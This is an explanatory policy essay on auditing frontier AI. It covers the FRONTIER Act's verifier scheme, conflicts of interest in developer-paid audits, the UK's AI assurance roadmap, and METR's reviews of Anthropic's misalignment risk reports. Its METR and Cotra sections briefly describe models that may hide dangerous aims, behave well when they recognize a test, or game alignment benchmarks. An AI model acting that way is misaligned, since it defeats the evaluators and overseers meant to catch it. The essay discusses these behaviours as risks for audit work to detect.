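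An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate over the findings first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that.

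Violations such as refusing access or failing to hire an IVO carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the bill sets no penalty for rejecting an IVO's advice. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, an IVO can only recommend corrections, although the Under Secretary's regulations might make some of them mandatory. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. Ignoring that order could cost $10 million a day. In less urgent cases, a developer that disagreed with its IVO might face only bad publicity.

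These requirements could take a long time to take effect. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting the first license. Very large developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on the work.

### Preemption and the voluntary accord

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

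King describes the clause as overriding "new" state laws, which leaves some doubt about whether it would also override laws already in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. If the summary is right, Illinois's audit mandate would end as soon as the bill became law, while the federal audits would not be due for another year. The clause would probably not override SB 813, because SB 813 places no obligations on developers.

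As of September 9, 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The White House has obtained a promise of audits without legislation. On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They are to choose the auditors before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Like Illinois's law, the accord does not provide for licensing auditors, but it is not legally binding.

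### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under all these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the organization that will judge it. The most serious objection is that this rewards lenient organizations.

Lenient testing methods can prevail even if nobody takes a bribe or knowingly cuts corners. If two IVOs sincerely disagree about how hard testers should try to defeat a model's safeguards, developers have an obvious reason to prefer the one that seldom finds problems.

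The incentive to be lenient is stronger in frontier AI because there are so few customers. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would cover only a "handful" of companies. A large accounting firm can withstand losing a client over a disagreement, but an IVO with two clients would lose perhaps half its income. Leniency would also be hard to prove. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build.

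Supporters answer that reputation and the threat of losing a license will keep verifiers honest. King argues that no developer wants an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but a developer can still want one that is easy to satisfy. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's books, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor, though that risk did not stop the firm from approving the books. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but thought it still lacked "truly independent verification."

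The bill bars compliance auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other, and it bans payment that depends on the audit's result. A developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year. The bill has no such payment rule for IVOs, whose judgments matter more. It leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations by the Under Secretary, who will have to explain how an IVO can be independent of the AI industry when AI developers pay its fees. The bill does not require developers to change IVOs periodically or to explain why they dismissed one.

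Other provisions are more promising. The government receives each report directly, so a developer cannot hide a bad one. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If the Under Secretary did this often and without warning, an IVO that ran weak tests would risk being exposed by a competitor. Frequent reassessments would take staff and money, which the bill does not guarantee. The threat of revocation also has the same weakness as in Ball's plan, because carrying it out could disrupt several developers at once.

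The bill also protects IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model that an IVO assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. One argument for this protection is that few firms would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also means that a careless IVO risks little more than its license. Credit rating agencies once had similar protection. SB 813 originally shielded developers, but the FRONTIER Act shields only the IVOs that assess their models.

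Compulsory liability insurance would give insurers a financial stake in the accuracy of the assessment. Suppose the law required a developer to carry $5 billion of coverage, and an insurer put the chance of a full claim at 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected cost would be $5 million a year. If a lenient verifier had misled the insurer and the true chance was 1 in 100, the expected cost would be $50 million a year, and the insurer would be charging far too little. An insurer therefore has a reason to choose an accurate verifier, even if the developer would prefer a more lenient one.

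The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. An accident that caused $200 billion in damage would cost this insurer the same $5 billion as one that caused $5 billion. Mistakes could also go unnoticed for years. Even if the chance of a claim is 1 in 100 each year, the insurer has about a 90% chance of going a decade without one. Competing insurers might cut their prices in the meantime and look prudent.

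Insurance also pays only when the developer is legally responsible, which may be hard to prove if a criminal misused the model. A House Democrat's draft bill from October 2026 would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. This kind of change would make compulsory insurance more effective, while liability shields like the one California first considered would undermine it.

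Anthropic has suggested a different remedy, in which the government or a pooled fund would pay evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of their registration, and Congress could charge them for assessments in the same way. Evaluators would then not have to bill the companies they assess.

Pooled money would not be enough if developers still chose their evaluators, because the evaluators they chose would get the fees. The fund or a public agency would have to assign evaluators to developers, which would remove the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark relied on to produce better methods. An agency could restore some competition by giving more work to evaluators whose findings held up when a second team repeated the tests. Evaluators would then compete to satisfy the agency instead of the developers, and the agency would need enough expertise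 to tell good work from bad.

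## The UK's AI assurance roadmap and the supply of qualified auditors

California's trade groups argued that legislators could not require AI audits while almost nobody was qualified to perform them. The British government has started by trying to increase the supply of auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is a plan to build an AI assurance profession, but it does not require any company to hire an auditor. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had published a first roadmap in December 2021, and DSIT published its first analysis of the AI assurance market in November 2024.

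### A growing market of uncertain quality

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that 524 companies operate in the UK's AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people, and that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The foreword to its *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) predicts a market of "over" £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcome the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. A statement to Parliament on the day the roadmap was published gave £18.8 billion as the most the market might reach. Independent assessors account for only a small part of either figure, because the market also includes other assurance businesses.

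Customers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but none comes from an organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Assurance firms also struggle to hire. Working with DSIT, the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to understand the technology, regulation, particular industries and effects on society. Firms train them in-house because outside courses are expensive and rarely practical.

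Even skilled assessors may not get the data, models or documents they need, because clients worry about confidentiality or don't realize how risky their systems are. DSIT also says the market gives firms little incentive to invest in new testing methods. Hadfield and Clark expected compulsory purchase to solve this problem by guaranteeing customers to whoever invented a better method.

### Certifying people, methods or firms

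DSIT considered three ways to vouch for the quality of AI audits. Suppose an employer hires an outside firm to check whether its software for screening job applicants discriminates against women. A professional body could certify or register the individual auditor, a certifier could confirm that the firm's bias test follows a recognized standard, or UKAS could accredit the firm as competent and impartial. DSIT left certification of the screening software itself outside the plan.

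DSIT prefers to start with people, mainly because the alternatives depend on technical standards still being developed. Certifying a bias test might suggest that experts agree on how to measure bias when they do not, and a firm with a certified test would find it harder to switch to a better one. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer security products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and the cost deters many companies.

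Accrediting AI assurance firms is difficult because their services vary so much. UKAS is developing a narrow form of accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's main standard for managing AI. That standard lets each business define fairness for itself, so an employer could not tell from a certificate whether its software treats women fairly.

Certifying people still requires standards, because nobody can train or examine auditors on reliable tests that experts have yet to develop. DSIT accepts that a regulated profession would be premature. It first wants a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and a list of the information each kind of assessment requires. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. One model is the UK Cyber Security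 Council, which sets professional standards for cyber security.

### Progress by late 2026

DSIT gave this work to a consortium. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported the launch on June 9, 2026, nine months after the roadmap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* sets out who does what. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads on creating the profession. The National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute lead on measurement and innovation, and techUK, a trade association, leads an industry advisory group. The code of ethics is a task for the consortium's first year, so it may not appear until mid-2027.

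DSIT also promised £11 million for new ways to assess highly capable AI systems, about 1% of its estimate of the market's value in 2024. It planned to open the fund to applicants in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether it did.

The warmest responses came from organizations with a role in the plan. BCS said the roadmap reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and offers a certificate in building ethical AI, so it could benefit from the profession it is helping to design. ICAEW (2025), the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, was more reserved, noting that questions remain about what good AI assurance looks like.

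Sources also disagree about how many customers the profession will have. techUK, which speaks for companies that would sell these services, says that investors now ask for evidence of assurance, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. CETaS, a security research center at the Alan Turing Institute, studied the market in defense and national security and found limited demand as well as limited supply.

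### Competition without compulsion

The roadmap's text does not mention Hadfield or Clark, and DSIT bases its case on economic growth instead of the failures of regulation. The department expects businesses to adopt more AI if they can trust it, and it hopes that British firms will earn money by providing evidence that AI systems are trustworthy. The UK has therefore arrived at a similar market for different reasons, with private firms competing to assess AI systems.

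The UK plan has competition but none of the other four features of a regulatory market. The government sets no safety outcomes for assessors, does not license them, and gains no power to remove those that do poor work. Nobody has to hire an assessor, whereas Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire auditors and the FRONTIER Act would require this nationally.

A voluntary market can still help a company that wants to know whether a product works. A hospital choosing software to read scans has good reason to pay for a thorough test, and certification of assessors' staff would help it choose an assessor. But a company that expects a bad result can avoid hiring anyone. Sharing information with an assessor is also voluntary. DSIT plans to develop guidelines on what clients should share, but if a client refuses, the assessor can only complain or turn down the work.

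### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Certifying auditors is most useful if a competent auditor can tell whether a system is safe. For the most advanced models, some of the best evidence on whether auditors can do this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities and risks.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably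 limit much of the remaining danger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR reports that Anthropic's comments led to small changes but did not alter any conclusion.

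METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability will no longer be a reason to think the risk is low once models improve, whereas a safeguard that works might also restrain a stronger model.

METR could not rule out misalignment and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims. If a test would expose such aims half the time and the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%. If the test would expose them only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 9%, so the assessor learns very little from a pass. Nobody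 knows how often the existing tests would expose such aims. A model might also behave well because it recognizes a test, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that this may happen more often than the company believes.

Still, a single confidential document gave METR examples missing from the public version, and these suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. An outside reader can also get a developer to correct its arguments. In May, METR (2026) had found that part of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

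### More access, less public evidence

METR soon got much more direct access to the evidence. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Anthropic also gave them computers and a place to work, and it could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

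Their first results concerned the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for this danger.

Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different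 conclusion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In September, Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such arrangements could not work, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

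METR's willingness to publish criticism is evidence against the suggestion that these ties make it lenient. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could end it. The FRONTIER Act would legally require such access.

### Grading the assurance

Because audits differ so much in access and depth, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence each audit deserves. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the work. The paper's many coauthors include Dean Ball and staff of Fathom and METR, and some coauthors work for organizations that could gain business or influence from more auditing.

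At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly, including its security, its decision-making and the AI systems it uses only internally. The paper recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet.

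METR's October review relied on the company's own account, so it offered limited assurance by these criteria even though experts wrote it. The November work had the deeper access that Level 2 calls for, but examined one kind of risk instead of the whole company. A label stating the level would warn readers not to treat either as a general certificate of safety. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, since a new model or a change in safeguards can make a finding misleading within days.

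The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop standards from it. Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that some details should stay secret and that experts can judge them on the public's behalf, as financial auditors do. This arrangement works better in accounting, where an investor who reads an auditor's opinion knows roughly which procedures the auditor followed. Without agreed procedures, the public has to trust the assessor's personal judgment, and hiding the evidence makes it harder to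 agree on procedures. For risks such as loss of control, Cotra's argument is therefore stronger for now.

The AVERI-led paper proposes more supervision of auditors than the UK government does. It recommends an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects accounting firms. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. These waiting periods would protect auditors' independence but shrink the supply of auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them work for the companies that build them.
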